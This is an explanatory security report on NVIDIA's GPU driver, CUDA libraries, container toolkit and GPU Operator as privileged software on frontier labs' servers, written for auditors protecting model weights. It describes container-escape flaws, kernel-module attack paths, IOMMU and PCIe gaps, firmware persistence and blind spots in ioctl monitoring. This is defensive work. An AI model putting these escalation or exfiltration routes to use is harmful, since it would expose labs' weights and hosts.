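# NVIDIA's GPU drivers, CUDA and container toolkit as a privileged dependency of frontier AI labs

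## The software between an AI model and an NVIDIA GPU, and who relies on it

NVIDIA makes most of the processors that run large AI models, and it also writes the software that operates them. A server with these processors needs NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the operating system, and its CUDA libraries, which run inside the AI program. Most such servers also have NVIDIA's container toolkit, which gives programs packaged in containers access to the processors. Some of this software can control the whole machine. Most frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, install it on computers that hold those models, so a single flaw or tampered release could expose the work of several competitors at once.

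### From the model to the chip

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. To answer a question, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies those by the weights layer after layer, and repeats the calculation for each word fragment in the reply. An ordinary processor (CPU) does this arithmetic slowly because it has a modest number of powerful cores built for varied work. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on different numbers at once, with its own fast memory beside them.

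The server's operating system, usually Linux, is built around a kernel, the program that controls which other programs may use which memory and devices. The kernel runs in a privileged mode of the CPU, with access to everything on the machine. Ordinary programs lack that privilege and have to go through the kernel for almost anything outside their own memory. A driver is the code that operates a particular device, and NVIDIA's kernel driver runs inside the Linux kernel with the kernel's full powers. Firmware runs on a processor inside the device itself. Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain one called the GPU System Processor (GSP), whose firmware does much of the driver's work. NVIDIA has published source code for the Linux kernel driver since 2022, but not for the GSP firmware.

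CUDA lets people who are not driver engineers program the chip. It includes a way to write GPU programs in languages such as C++, a compiler, and libraries of ready-made operations that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for each generation of hardware. NVIDIA credits the GPU cores and the CUDA libraries together for making training and inference (running a finished model) faster than on a CPU alone, in its notes on a model released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

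A researcher writes the model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the CUDA libraries. These libraries run in user space, inside the ordinary program and with only that program's rights. To get started, they open a device file that belongs to NVIDIA's kernel driver and send it requests, called ioctls, for example to reserve a block of GPU memory. The kernel driver checks each request and passes much of the work to the GSP firmware. Once the memory and work queues exist, the libraries can place most calculations directly into a queue that the GPU reads, without further ioctls. Relatively few calculations therefore pass through the kernel driver, but it controls which program can reach which part of the GPU.

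Operators usually package an AI program and the files it needs in a container, which the kernel isolates from other containers on the same machine. All of those containers share the kernel of the host, the machine they run on, so an attacker who gains control of that kernel, or of a driver inside it, controls every container there. A virtual machine is a heavier alternative, a complete simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs it and isolates it from other virtual machines. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine normally still has to compromise the hypervisor to reach the host.

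By default, a container has no access to the GPU. The container toolkit adds the necessary device files and libraries to the container, and to do so it runs some code on the host as root, the account with full control of the machine. In a September 2024 report on a flaw in the toolkit, the cloud-security company Wiz called it the industry standard for giving containers GPU access and noted that many AI platforms and virtual machine images come with it preinstalled. NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs the toolkit automatically on clusters managed by Kubernetes, the usual system for running containers across many machines.

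Wiz's researchers had come to examine the toolkit through their research on AI hosting services such as Hugging Face and Replicate, which tended to run different customers' models in containers on shared machines, sometimes on the same GPU. Wiz concluded that containers are too weak to be the only barrier between customers and recommended adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization. A lab that runs only its own jobs on its own servers faces less danger than a service that accepts containers from strangers. But the lab's jobs still use outside code, and a container image from a careless or hostile supplier can also do harm on a private cluster.

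### Why the weights lie open on the GPU

A lab can encrypt its weights on disk and in transit over the network. Before the model can run, a program on the server has to decrypt them and load them into GPU memory, because the GPU's arithmetic units work on plain numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. The weights therefore stay unencrypted in memory throughout a training run and for as long as the model serves users, which can mean weeks without a break.

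OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, illustrates how much memory a model's weights take up. It has roughly 120 billion weights, most of them stored in four bits each, for a total of about 60 gigabytes. NVIDIA notes that it fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-center GPU, so one compromised machine can hold the whole model. Engineers split larger models over several GPUs, and a thief who reads the memory of one gets only a fragment. However, every machine in the group runs the same driver, so a method that works on one is likely to work on the rest. A busy service also keeps many complete copies of the model running side by side, and the host may hold the key that decrypted the model's files.

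None of this is unique to NVIDIA. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says the large high-bandwidth memory on Google's own chips helps them handle large models. The weights sit in that memory just as they do in a GPU's. Some recent hardware can block the host's software from accessing GPU memory, which reduces the number of programs an operator has to trust, but the GPU still computes on unencrypted numbers.

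### Which labs run on NVIDIA

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now a division of SpaceX, comes closest to relying on NVIDIA for everything. Musk put the number of GPUs training its Grok models at its Colossus 1 site at more than 230,000, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk: 230K AI GPUs train Grok at Colossus 1* (2025), and planned a first batch of 550,000 newer NVIDIA GPUs for Colossus 2. The company's own later count for Colossus 1, in SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), was over 220,000, all from NVIDIA. There may be exceptions at the margin: Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI* names AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, among the suppliers with which SpaceX deals.

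OpenAI trains its models on NVIDIA hardware and has begun to serve them on other chips too. NVIDIA's post *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* (2026) says that OpenAI trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on GB200 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's own announcement of the earlier GPT-5.2, reproduced by Wccftech, also said that its large-scale training was based on NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's data centers. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell systems in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026).

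OpenAI uses the other chips in its fleet mostly to answer users' requests. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would add 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, which makes very large, fast chips. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *Cerebras secures multiyear OpenAI inference agreement* that OpenAI already serves one model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on Cerebras chips. OpenAI made limited use of AMD GPUs in 2025, and AMD expected the first phase of a 6-gigawatt rollout to begin in the second half of 2026. OpenAI has also designed an inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom for deployment from the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026).

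OpenAI's planned computing capacity depends less on a single supplier than its current machines do. NVIDIA said in its post on GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had committed to more than 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. The Broadcom plan is for another 10, according to *OpenAI's latest multi-billion dollar chip deal would give it six gigawatts*. With AMD and Cerebras included, NVIDIA would supply less than half of the total if every deal were completed. Deals of this size take years, and some may shrink.

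Microsoft rents machines to other labs and also trains its own models. In August 2025 it said it had trained one of them, MAI-1-preview, on about 15,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It also built a cluster of NVIDIA's GB300 systems for OpenAI in its Azure cloud, and NVIDIA described a goal of hundreds of thousands of such GPUs across Azure. Microsoft is also looking for alternatives to NVIDIA. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) reported that Microsoft plans to rely more on its own chips, and AMD lists Azure among the places where its Helios racks will be installed.

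Meta reported using 7.38 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s to train Llama 4, its model family released in April 2025. Ten months later, Meta (2026) announced an agreement for up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. It is moving from near-total reliance on NVIDIA toward a mix of chips.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in April that it trains and runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware: Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and NVIDIA GPUs. Amazon is its primary cloud provider and training partner, and Claude uses more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to an Anthropic statement in Wccftech's *Amazon Doubles Down On Anthropic With $5 Billion Fresh Injection*. NVIDIA's share of Anthropic's hardware grew sharply in May 2026, when Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, as Axios reported in *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Another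 company owns that site, so its contract with Anthropic determines who installs driver updates there and how quickly. Anthropic also uses some AMD GPUs and will deploy up to 2 gigawatts more, starting in the first half of 2027, according to AMD.

Google DeepMind is the exception. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own TPUs, and Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that Gemini Robotics ER 2 was also trained on TPUs. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* presents the chips as suitable for both training and serving, and says they power Gemini. However, in April 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own data centers on NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, which puts NVIDIA's software on the same systems as Gemini's weights.

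OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic therefore share this dependency, but Google DeepMind mostly does not. IDC analysts (2026) took the Colossus deal as evidence that NVIDIA has kept its hold on frontier-scale computing, and the labs' training records support that view.

A lab's share of NVIDIA chips is a poor measure of its risk of weight theft, though, because a thief needs only one complete copy. If Anthropic serves a Claude model on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, an attacker can look for a weakness in any of the three sets of software, and each added kind of chip gives the attacker more places to look. Using several kinds of chip does help with outages, because the others keep working when a bad driver release stops the NVIDIA machines. It also lowers the risk for models that a lab keeps off NVIDIA hardware altogether. But AMD's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need privileged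 drivers too, so a lab that leaves NVIDIA still has to trust a chip vendor. Google is a partial exception because it employs the people who write the software for its own chips.

### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

Security staff refer to a known flaw by its identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog, so that everyone uses the same name for it. Each identifier contains a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit flaw that Wiz found. The American nonprofit MITRE runs the catalog and authorizes other organizations, including NVIDIA, to issue identifiers, so NVIDIA usually numbers the flaws in its own products. An identifier doesn't indicate how severe a flaw is, and flaws that nobody has reported don't have one.

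The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates severity from 0 to 10. The person scoring a flaw answers fixed questions about whether an attacker can reach it over a network or needs an account on the machine, what rights the attacker must already have, whether a user has to be tricked into helping, and how much the flaw could damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score, and 9.0 or above counts as critical. The Stack reported that CVE-2024-0132 scored 9.0. The base score, which is the figure usually published, leaves out the circumstances of a particular cluster. Wiz advised operators to judge how urgent that flaw was by how much they trusted the container images they ran, and warned that a host with no connection to the public internet could still be at risk.

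### Three ways the dependency can fail

The most familiar danger is an accidental flaw in NVIDIA's code that lets someone with limited access to a machine gain more. CVE-2024-0132, for example, could let an attacker who controlled a container image take over the host. A corrected version of the software removes the flaw.

A machine stays vulnerable until its operator installs the fix. Wiz reported the flaw it had found on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on September 26. Operators could do little before the release because they didn't know about the flaw, but once it was public, every host still running the old version was a known target. Wiz withheld the technical details for a while to give operators time to update. Updating a driver usually means stopping the jobs on that machine, so operators are strongly tempted to wait when the job is a training run on thousands of GPUs.

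An attacker could compromise a lab through a malicious update even if NVIDIA's code had no flaws. Someone who had broken into NVIDIA's systems, stolen its signing keys or taken a job there could put hostile code into a release, which the labs' own administrators would then install with full privileges. At first, the labs would have no CVE number to look up and no patch to apply. The labs that install updates fastest are best protected against ordinary flaws, but they would be the first to run the hostile code.

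## Working out what each component is allowed to do on a server

Following a single job through a server shows more about what each NVIDIA package could do to the machine than a list of the installed packages does. Suppose a researcher starts a container on a server with eight GPUs, loads a model onto one and runs a calculation while colleagues' jobs occupy the other seven. By the time the calculation starts, NVIDIA's code has run as root on the host, under the researcher's account, inside the kernel and on a processor in the GPU.

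### Starting the container

A program called runc creates most containers. It runs as root, sets up namespaces (kernel features that give a group of programs its own view of files, processes and the network) and starts the job inside them. The toolkit adds a thin wrapper around runc. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls this wrapper the NVIDIA Container Runtime. It receives the container's description, adds what the GPU requires and passes the result to runc.

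In the toolkit's older "legacy" mode, the wrapper adds NVIDIA's hook, a program that runc runs as root on the host after creating the container but before the job starts. The hook reads the description to find out which GPUs the container should get, then calls another program, nvidia-container-cli, which mounts the GPUs' device files and the host's copies of NVIDIA's libraries inside the container. Wiz pointed out that all this happens before the container's main restrictions take effect, and that the hook works on files from the container image. Code running as root on the host is therefore handling file names that a stranger may have chosen.

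Version 1.18.0 of the toolkit changed the default method, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the toolkit. By default, the wrapper now generates a CDI specification, a list of devices and files in a standard format, as each container starts, and runc does the mounting itself. In the newest Kubernetes arrangement, described in Kubernetes' documentation for its NVIDIA GPU driver plugin, a plugin on each machine writes the CDI file. Neither design normally uses NVIDIA's old mounting code, but some hooks remain, such as one that updates the container's index of libraries. The blogger kidbomb explains in *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)* that runc finds such a hook's program on the host and runs it in the container's namespaces. NVIDIA still supports legacy mode, so an administrator has to check which mode is active.

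Linux user namespaces can limit the damage from a hostile container by mapping its root account to an ordinary account on the host. The GPU Operator doesn't support them for GPU jobs. NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* explains that the toolkit's hook fails because it runs under the ordinary account and can't read the container's description. Toolkit 1.20.1 fixes a related error for crun, an alternative to runc, so the restriction may not last. For now, root inside a GPU job's container is the same account as root on the host, though it has fewer rights and can see less of the system.

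An attacker can reach the toolkit by supplying the container's image or settings before the job starts, but a running job can't call it. A successful attack gives the attacker root on the host. Even read-only access to the host's files can be enough to get root, because those files include the socket through which Docker, a common container manager, accepts commands. A program can send commands to that socket even through a read-only mount, and can use them to start another container with full privileges.

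### From the CUDA library to the kernel modules

The researcher's program now starts under its own account and loads the CUDA library. An attacker who controls the library inside this container gets what the program already has: its model weights, its data and any passwords or keys it holds. But the library files belong to the host, so an attacker who can change them there gets into every GPU job that later starts on that machine.

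The library opens /dev/nvidiactl, which accepts general requests, and a numbered file for the GPU, such as /dev/nvidia0. It also opens /dev/nvidia-uvm, which handles memory that the CPU and GPU share. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) traces where each file leads. gVisor is Google's software for isolating containers.

Programs send commands through /dev/nvidiactl and the numbered files to nvidia.ko, the main kernel module. It handles a few commands directly and passes most of them to a large subsystem called the resource manager. The resource manager represents each thing a job uses, such as a GPU or a block of memory, as a numbered object. A program creates an object with one ioctl and works on it with others. By default, the driver rejects a request that refers to an object created through someone else's opening of /dev/nvidiactl. Keeping two jobs' GPU memory separate depends on checks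 like this.

A different module, nvidia-uvm.ko, handles /dev/nvidia-uvm. If a program uses CUDA's "unified memory", this module moves data between host and GPU memory whenever the CPU or GPU accesses data in the other's memory.

Both modules are part of the kernel driver, so an attacker who controls either one can become root and reach the weights on all eight GPUs. Quarkslab, a French security company, demonstrated the main step of such an attack on a laptop, using flaws in the two modules to read and write kernel memory from an ordinary process. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in October 2025.

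The driver matters when an attacker starts in a less valuable job, such as a student's experiment or a test that runs code written by a model, and the weights are in another container on the same machine. An attacker who already controls the job that holds the weights doesn't need to attack the driver.

### Why ordinary jobs have to send ioctls

Most programs access a disk by calling a few standard kernel functions, such as read and write, and the kernel's file system decides what to send to the disk. Linux has no comparable layer for CUDA. The CUDA library uses NVIDIA's own protocol to communicate with NVIDIA's kernel modules, and a job that can't use that protocol can't get GPU memory or a work queue.

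NVIDIA's driver has to accept complicated input from untrusted programs. Quarkslab found that unprivileged users can reach most of the ioctls on the modules' device files. Restricting those files to root would be worse, because every AI job would then have to run as root. Administrators could put an intermediary such as gVisor between the job and the driver, but it would still have to forward the requests that CUDA needs.

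A small CUDA program uses much of this interface. gVisor's developers recorded 14 different ioctl commands to nvidia.ko from a minimal test. One of them, NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL, carries a second command number inside the data it points to, and the test used well over a dozen of these inner commands. Linux's standard system call filter, seccomp, can block an ioctl by its outer number, but it can't follow a pointer to read the inner one. An administrator can therefore use seccomp to block commands that CUDA never sends, but not to allow only the safe uses of NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL.

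NVIDIA also reserves the right to change the layout of these requests between driver versions, so outsiders can't rely on one detailed filter across versions. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* says there is no specification for an auditor to review. Edera sells an isolation product and has a reason to make the problem sound bad, but gVisor's developers had the same difficulty and had to support each driver version separately. NVIDIA's published header files do help. Quarkslab used them to work out how to send requests without NVIDIA's libraries.

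File permissions can limit which accounts are able to reach the GPU driver. On NVIDIA's data-center systems, the utility nvidia-modprobe creates the main device files with access for all users. The Linux distribution Gentoo limits them to members of one group, and a comment in its driver settings, *nvidia 595*, warns that those members may be able to "crash, compromise, or irreparably damage the machine". Such a group keeps out accounts that don't need the GPU, such as the web server's, but it doesn't restrict GPU jobs, which have to run as members.

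A job in a container can open only the device files it received. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, most CUDA programs need only the files described above. gVisor leaves out the device files that control displays and GPU partitions. Edera's list of files in an ordinary GPU container also includes /dev/nvidia-uvm-tools, which debugging and profiling programs use. An auditor who finds this file in a production container should ask whether the job needs it.

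### The GPU's firmware and the first calculation

An ordinary job can't contact the GSP firmware directly, but the messages nvidia.ko sends to the firmware may contain values the job chose. An attacker who controlled the GSP could read the memory of every job on that GPU. To take over the host, the attacker would then have to attack it through direct memory access or by sending the kernel driver a malicious reply.

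The kernel driver loads the GSP firmware from the host's disk when it initializes the GPU, and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it. Malicious code that got into the running firmware would disappear when the GPU was reset. Code that survives a reinstallation of Linux has to be stored elsewhere, such as in a flash chip on the GPU board, on a network card or in the small computer used to manage the server remotely. An attacker with root on the host can try to write to these chips. To get past the GPU's signature check, the attacker would need a flaw in the check or access to NVIDIA's signing key. Other parts of the server may have weaker checks, so an operator who finds that an attacker had root can't assume that reinstalling Linux will remove all the malicious code.

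According to NVIDIA's release notes for toolkit 1.20.1, containers on hosts with driver R615 or later now receive the GPU firmware files that the driver needs while running. These files come from the host, so the auditor should also confirm that the container can't write to them.

In the last step before the calculation, the CUDA library sets up a queue that lets the program submit work without further ioctls. The library opens a device file again, sends an ioctl that links a piece of GPU memory to that open file, and has Linux map the memory into the program's address space. The program then adds work to the queue by writing to what looks like ordinary memory. Security software that records ioctls will capture this setup but not the calculations or most of the data, so it wouldn't detect a job copying its own weights out of the GPU.

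### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

The model's weights still have to get from host memory to the GPU. The kernel driver "pins" the pages of host memory that hold them, which stops Linux from moving the pages or giving them to another program, and tells the GPU where the pages are. A copying circuit in the GPU then fetches the weights by itself, which is called direct memory access (DMA). Without DMA, the CPU would spend a long time copying every byte while the GPU sat idle.

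DMA bypasses the CPU's memory protection. Without another safeguard, a GPU given a wrong address could read or overwrite any part of host memory, including the kernel. Even if the address was correct, the driver could release a page too early, and Linux could then give that page to a different program while the GPU still had access.

The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is a circuit between the devices and host memory. For each device, the kernel keeps a table of the memory pages that the device may use. The IOMMU checks every address a device sends against that device's table and blocks any that aren't in it. If the table lists only the buffers that the driver has prepared for the GPU, hijacked GPU firmware could reach those buffers but not the rest of host memory.

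The IOMMU protects the host from the GPU but not from the GPU's driver, because the kernel fills in the IOMMU's table at the driver's request and an attacker who controls nvidia.ko can add more pages. The IOMMU also treats a GPU as a single device, so it can't separate two jobs that share one. The GPU has its own page tables for that, which NVIDIA's driver and firmware maintain. Data sent over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, doesn't pass through the host's IOMMU.

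An IOMMU can also be on but restrict very little. Linux has a passthrough mode in which devices on the host can reach all of its memory, and some administrators choose it for speed. The `type` file in each directory under `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups` shows which mode applies, and "identity" means the group's devices aren't restricted.

The PCI Express switches inside the server are another gap. They can forward data directly between devices, bypassing the IOMMU, unless a feature called Access Control Services forces the data through it. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* lists Access Control Services among the host settings needed for jobs in virtual machines. Operators of training clusters often turn the feature off because the longer route slows traffic between GPUs and network cards. An operator who later adds virtual machines to such a cluster has to turn it back on.

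### Helpers with high privileges

A large cluster also runs NVIDIA software that no job calls directly. The GPU Operator installs the toolkit, the driver and several smaller programs. It runs them in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that Kubernetes manages together.

According to NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*, several of these pods, including those for the driver and the toolkit, run in privileged mode, which removes most of a container's restrictions. They also share the host's process and inter-process communication namespaces. NVIDIA says they need this access to use the host's files and devices, restart system services, and load and unload kernel modules. A container that can load a kernel module can do anything on the machine, so the main benefit of running these components in containers is easier installation.

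NVIDIA advises giving only the cluster's administrator access to the Operator's namespace (a named section of a Kubernetes cluster). An attacker who steals an account that can create pods there or replace their images gets root on every GPU machine. An attacker with a driver flaw would have to break into those machines one at a time, so such an account should have at least as much protection as the driver.

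The Operator's smaller programs have broad powers too. The device plugin tells Kubernetes which GPUs are free. SentinelOne's *GPU Device Plugins* shows an example in which it runs as root in privileged mode, with the host's entire file system mounted. MIG Manager, which divides GPUs into partitions, copies a program to the host and runs it there, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the GPU Operator.

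The monitoring agent, DCGM Exporter, publishes each GPU's temperature, load and errors. It needs access to every GPU, so an attacker who took it over could send ioctls for all of them. Since Operator version 26.3.2, administrators can have it add details of each job to its measurements. If they do, the Operator lets it read the descriptions of all pods in the cluster, which sometimes contain passwords that users have put in environment variables.

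Monitoring agents get their GPUs without going through Kubernetes's normal allocation, and an optional NVIDIA plugin for the container runtime is one way to do this. By default, only pods in the Operator's own namespace can use the plugin to request all GPUs, but a pod in any namespace can request a particular GPU. In NVIDIA's example, a pod does so with one line of metadata and no ordinary GPU request. A cluster that uses the plugin needs its own rule about who may write that line, or a user might be able to attach a job to a colleague's GPU.

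NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX servers also need a service called Fabric Manager to configure the connections between the GPUs, which exchange data through switch chips. NVIDIA's guide (2019, last revised September 2026) describes Fabric Manager as a privileged process that runs as root by default. Administrators can run it under an ordinary account, but they then have to set some file permissions again whenever the driver loads, preferably with an automatic rule. Stopping the service loses the state of the links, and the operator then has to reset every GPU that uses them. If virtual machines share the server, Fabric Manager also restricts which GPUs can exchange data with each other.

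On servers with A100 or H100 GPUs, Fabric Manager communicates by default through a network port that only programs on the same host can reach. A container normally can't connect to the port because it has its own network, but it can if it shares the host's network, an option the GPU Operator now offers for all its components. Administrators can replace the port with a socket file, which ordinary file permissions can protect.

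Containers can gain access to host services without anyone configuring it. According to a bug report to Red Hat, a customer's penetration testers found that a container could reach the socket of NVIDIA's persistence daemon, a host service that keeps the GPUs ready between jobs. The customer hadn't mounted the socket manually. The testers rated the exposure as high, though access to the socket doesn't by itself show that an attack would work.

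### An inventory of one eight-GPU server

The inventory below is for an HGX H100 server that runs several users' jobs in containers under Kubernetes, with the GPU Operator installed and the IOMMU restricting which memory each device can access. "Host root" includes access to the weights and data of every job on the machine.

| Component | Privilege | Who can reach it | Consequence of compromise |
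|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA libraries in a job | The job's own account | The job, its image and its input | That job's weights and data |
| Container toolkit | Root on the host | Anyone who can start a GPU container or supply its image | Host root |
| nvidia.ko | Kernel | Every GPU job, through /dev/nvidiactl and /dev/nvidia0 to /dev/nvidia7 | Host root |
| nvidia-uvm.ko | Kernel | Every GPU job, through /dev/nvidia-uvm | Host root |
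| GSP firmware, one copy per GPU | Processor inside the GPU | GPU jobs, indirectly through nvidia.ko | Memory of all jobs on that GPU, and host memory that the IOMMU allows |
| Firmware stored on the GPU board | Runs before the driver loads | Host root, subject to signature checks | A foothold that survives reinstallation |
| Driver for the four switch chips | Kernel | Programs on the host, and containers that receive its device files | Host root |
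| Fabric Manager | Root on the host by default | Programs on the host, and containers that share its network | Host root, and control of the links between GPUs |
| GPU Operator's driver and toolkit pods | Privileged containers | Cluster administrators, and anyone else with access to the Operator's namespace | Root on every GPU machine if the attacker controls the namespace |
| Device plugin and MIG Manager | Root, with access to the host's files | Kubernetes and cluster administrators | Host root |
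| DCGM Exporter | Container with access to all eight GPUs | Programs that can connect to its network port | Details of all jobs, and a position from which to attack the driver |

The hardware for such a table is easy to miscount, because searching a server's device list for "NVIDIA" does not always find all of it. On an HGX H100, the search returns 12 entries for eight GPUs and four switch chips. On the newer HGX B200, it returns only the GPUs. The host manages the B200's switches through a network chip listed under the name of Mellanox, a company that NVIDIA bought. On the B200, Fabric Manager has a companion service that also runs as root by default.

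The "who can reach it" column should be filled in by inspecting a running container, because configuration files can be wrong. NVIDIA fixed a fault in GPU Operator 26.3.3 that had put the device files for all of a machine's high-speed network connections into ordinary GPU containers. This gave jobs access to networks their owners hadn't requested, without any attack. An administrator who listed /dev inside one of the containers would have seen the extra files.

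The risks in the table also depend on how the lab schedules its jobs. If one job occupies all eight GPUs, an attacker inside it has no other model to steal from that machine while it runs. Host root is still valuable, because the attacker can wait for the next job or use the machine's credentials to reach other machines. Keeping experiments and valuable models on separate machines reduces the risk in the two kernel-module rows, but not in the Operator's row if both groups of machines belong to one Kubernetes cluster.

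## Reading the source code: what NVIDIA has opened and what stays closed

An auditor can use an inventory of privileges to see what each component could do to a server, but finding out what the code actually does is much easier with the source code, the text that programmers write. NVIDIA publishes the source of some components and ships others only as binaries, the compiled files that a processor runs, which take far longer to understand. Current GPU servers need both kinds, and the driver itself contains both.

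### From an option in 2022 to a requirement

NVIDIA published the source code of its Linux kernel modules in May 2022, starting with driver branch R515. Users can choose to take the code under either the MIT license or the GPL. The MIT license allows almost any use. The GPL, which also covers the Linux kernel, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source. Neither license requires a lab to publish changes it makes only for its own servers.

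At first, NVIDIA described the released code as ready for production on data-center GPUs from its Turing and Ampere generations, such as the A100, but only alpha quality on consumer and workstation cards. The closed modules remained the default.

In 2024 NVIDIA announced that branch R560 would install the open modules by default because they now performed at least as well as the closed ones. It recommended them for the Turing, Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper (including H100) generations. For Grace Hopper and Blackwell systems, it supported only the open modules. The notes for a much newer driver, 595.84, still limit Blackwell and all later GPUs to the open modules. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex on GB200 racks, which are Blackwell systems and so can't run the closed modules.

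GPUs older than Turing can't use the open modules. A V100, from the Volta generation, needs the closed ones, and so does a server that mixes V100s with newer cards. NVIDIA's *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* lists R580 as the last branch to support Maxwell, Pascal and Volta. In later branches, the open modules work on every GPU the driver supports.

An auditor can find out which version a server has by running `modinfo nvidia` and checking the license line, which reads "Dual MIT/GPL" for the open modules and "NVIDIA" for the closed ones. An H100 can run either, but some features work only with the open modules. One is confidential computing, which encrypts data traveling between the CPU and the GPU and keeps the host's software out of the GPU's memory.

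### How firmware made the opening possible

NVIDIA could publish its kernel modules because it had first moved much of their work to the GSP, a processor on the GPU. On older GPUs, the whole resource manager, the large subsystem that handles most requests from jobs, ran inside the host's kernel. Turing GPUs introduced the GSP, and in 2021 NVIDIA began shipping firmware for it with the Linux driver. That summer, *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021), a post on the technical blog threedots.ovh, noted the new 34 MB file and pointed out that it could allow a driver whose code on the main CPU was entirely open. Ten months later NVIDIA released one and said the gradual rollout of the GSP had made it possible.

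The resource manager is now split between the host's CPU, where one half receives the ioctls, and the GSP, where the other half operates the hardware. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reproduces the note in which NVIDIA's engineers described this split when they contributed the firmware to Linux's public firmware collection. NVIDIA publishes the source of the CPU half only, so it can keep much of the code that controls its hardware secret without putting any secret code into the Linux kernel.

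This arrangement helps protect the host. Code inside the kernel can read and change everything on the machine, whereas the IOMMU can restrict what the GSP's code can access. The arrangement does much less to protect the model's weights, because they sit in GPU memory, which the closed firmware helps to manage.

On some GPUs, though not on Blackwell servers, an administrator who distrusts the GSP firmware can turn it off with `NVreg_EnableGpuFirmware=0`, a setting documented in NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The open modules can't run without the firmware, so the administrator has to use the closed ones, which brings closed code back into the kernel.

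### How much an auditor can read

| Component | What NVIDIA publishes | What a lab can run |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Source code, under the MIT or GPL license | NVIDIA's build or its own |
| GSP firmware | Signed binaries | NVIDIA's binaries only |
| Boot loaders for the GSP | Binaries, stored in the open modules' repository | NVIDIA's binaries only |
| CUDA driver library and other user-space parts of the driver | Binaries | NVIDIA's binaries only |
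| Container toolkit | Source code, under the Apache 2.0 license | NVIDIA's build or its own |

The boot loaders, small programs that start the GSP, are easy to overlook. According to NVIDIA's note in Phoronix, a script extracts them from the repository of the open modules. An auditor who reads the whole repository will therefore find compiled code that the surrounding C source doesn't explain.

File sizes give a rough idea of how much privileged code is readable. threedots.ovh compared the files in the first open release. The core of the closed nvidia.ko was 44 MB, the core of the open one was 6.3 MB, and the GSP firmware was 39 MB. The core of the open display module added 1.8 MB. Of the roughly 47 MB in the open cores and firmware combined, about 8 MB was readable, or roughly a sixth.

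That fraction is too pessimistic, because most of the firmware file is data. Its main block of executable code takes up about 9.7 MB, according to the section list on threedots.ovh. If only that block counts, the readable share rises to a little under half. This figure is also rough, because the 8 MB of open binaries includes data and leaves out nvidia-uvm.ko, and code for the same task can vary in size between types of processor. The files have also changed since 2022. An auditor can read all of NVIDIA's code in the Linux kernel, and probably between a sixth and a half of the kernel driver and GSP firmware combined.

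The open code includes much of what an attacker inside a job would target first. The open modules receive every ioctl and check whether a job may use a particular object. The container toolkit, which includes code that runs as root on the host, is also open. The closed CUDA driver library has no special privileges, but its secrecy matters too because it runs inside the program that holds the weights. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) point out in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* that most of the logic behind CUDA operations is in this closed user-space code.

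AMD's GPUs also use closed firmware, so a lab that switched to AMD still wouldn't have a fully readable stack. Phoronix found 80 MB of firmware for AMD's GPUs in the same Linux collection, compared with 62 MB for NVIDIA's, but the AMD firmware covered more than a decade of products and NVIDIA's covered three generations.

### Reviewing and compiling the modules

Few labs have the staff to review the whole kernel driver. A team with a few weeks could concentrate on the code that handles ioctls from ordinary jobs and the code that reads replies from the GSP. If the driver uses a length or an address from a reply without checking it, hijacked firmware may be able to exploit the mistake to attack the host.

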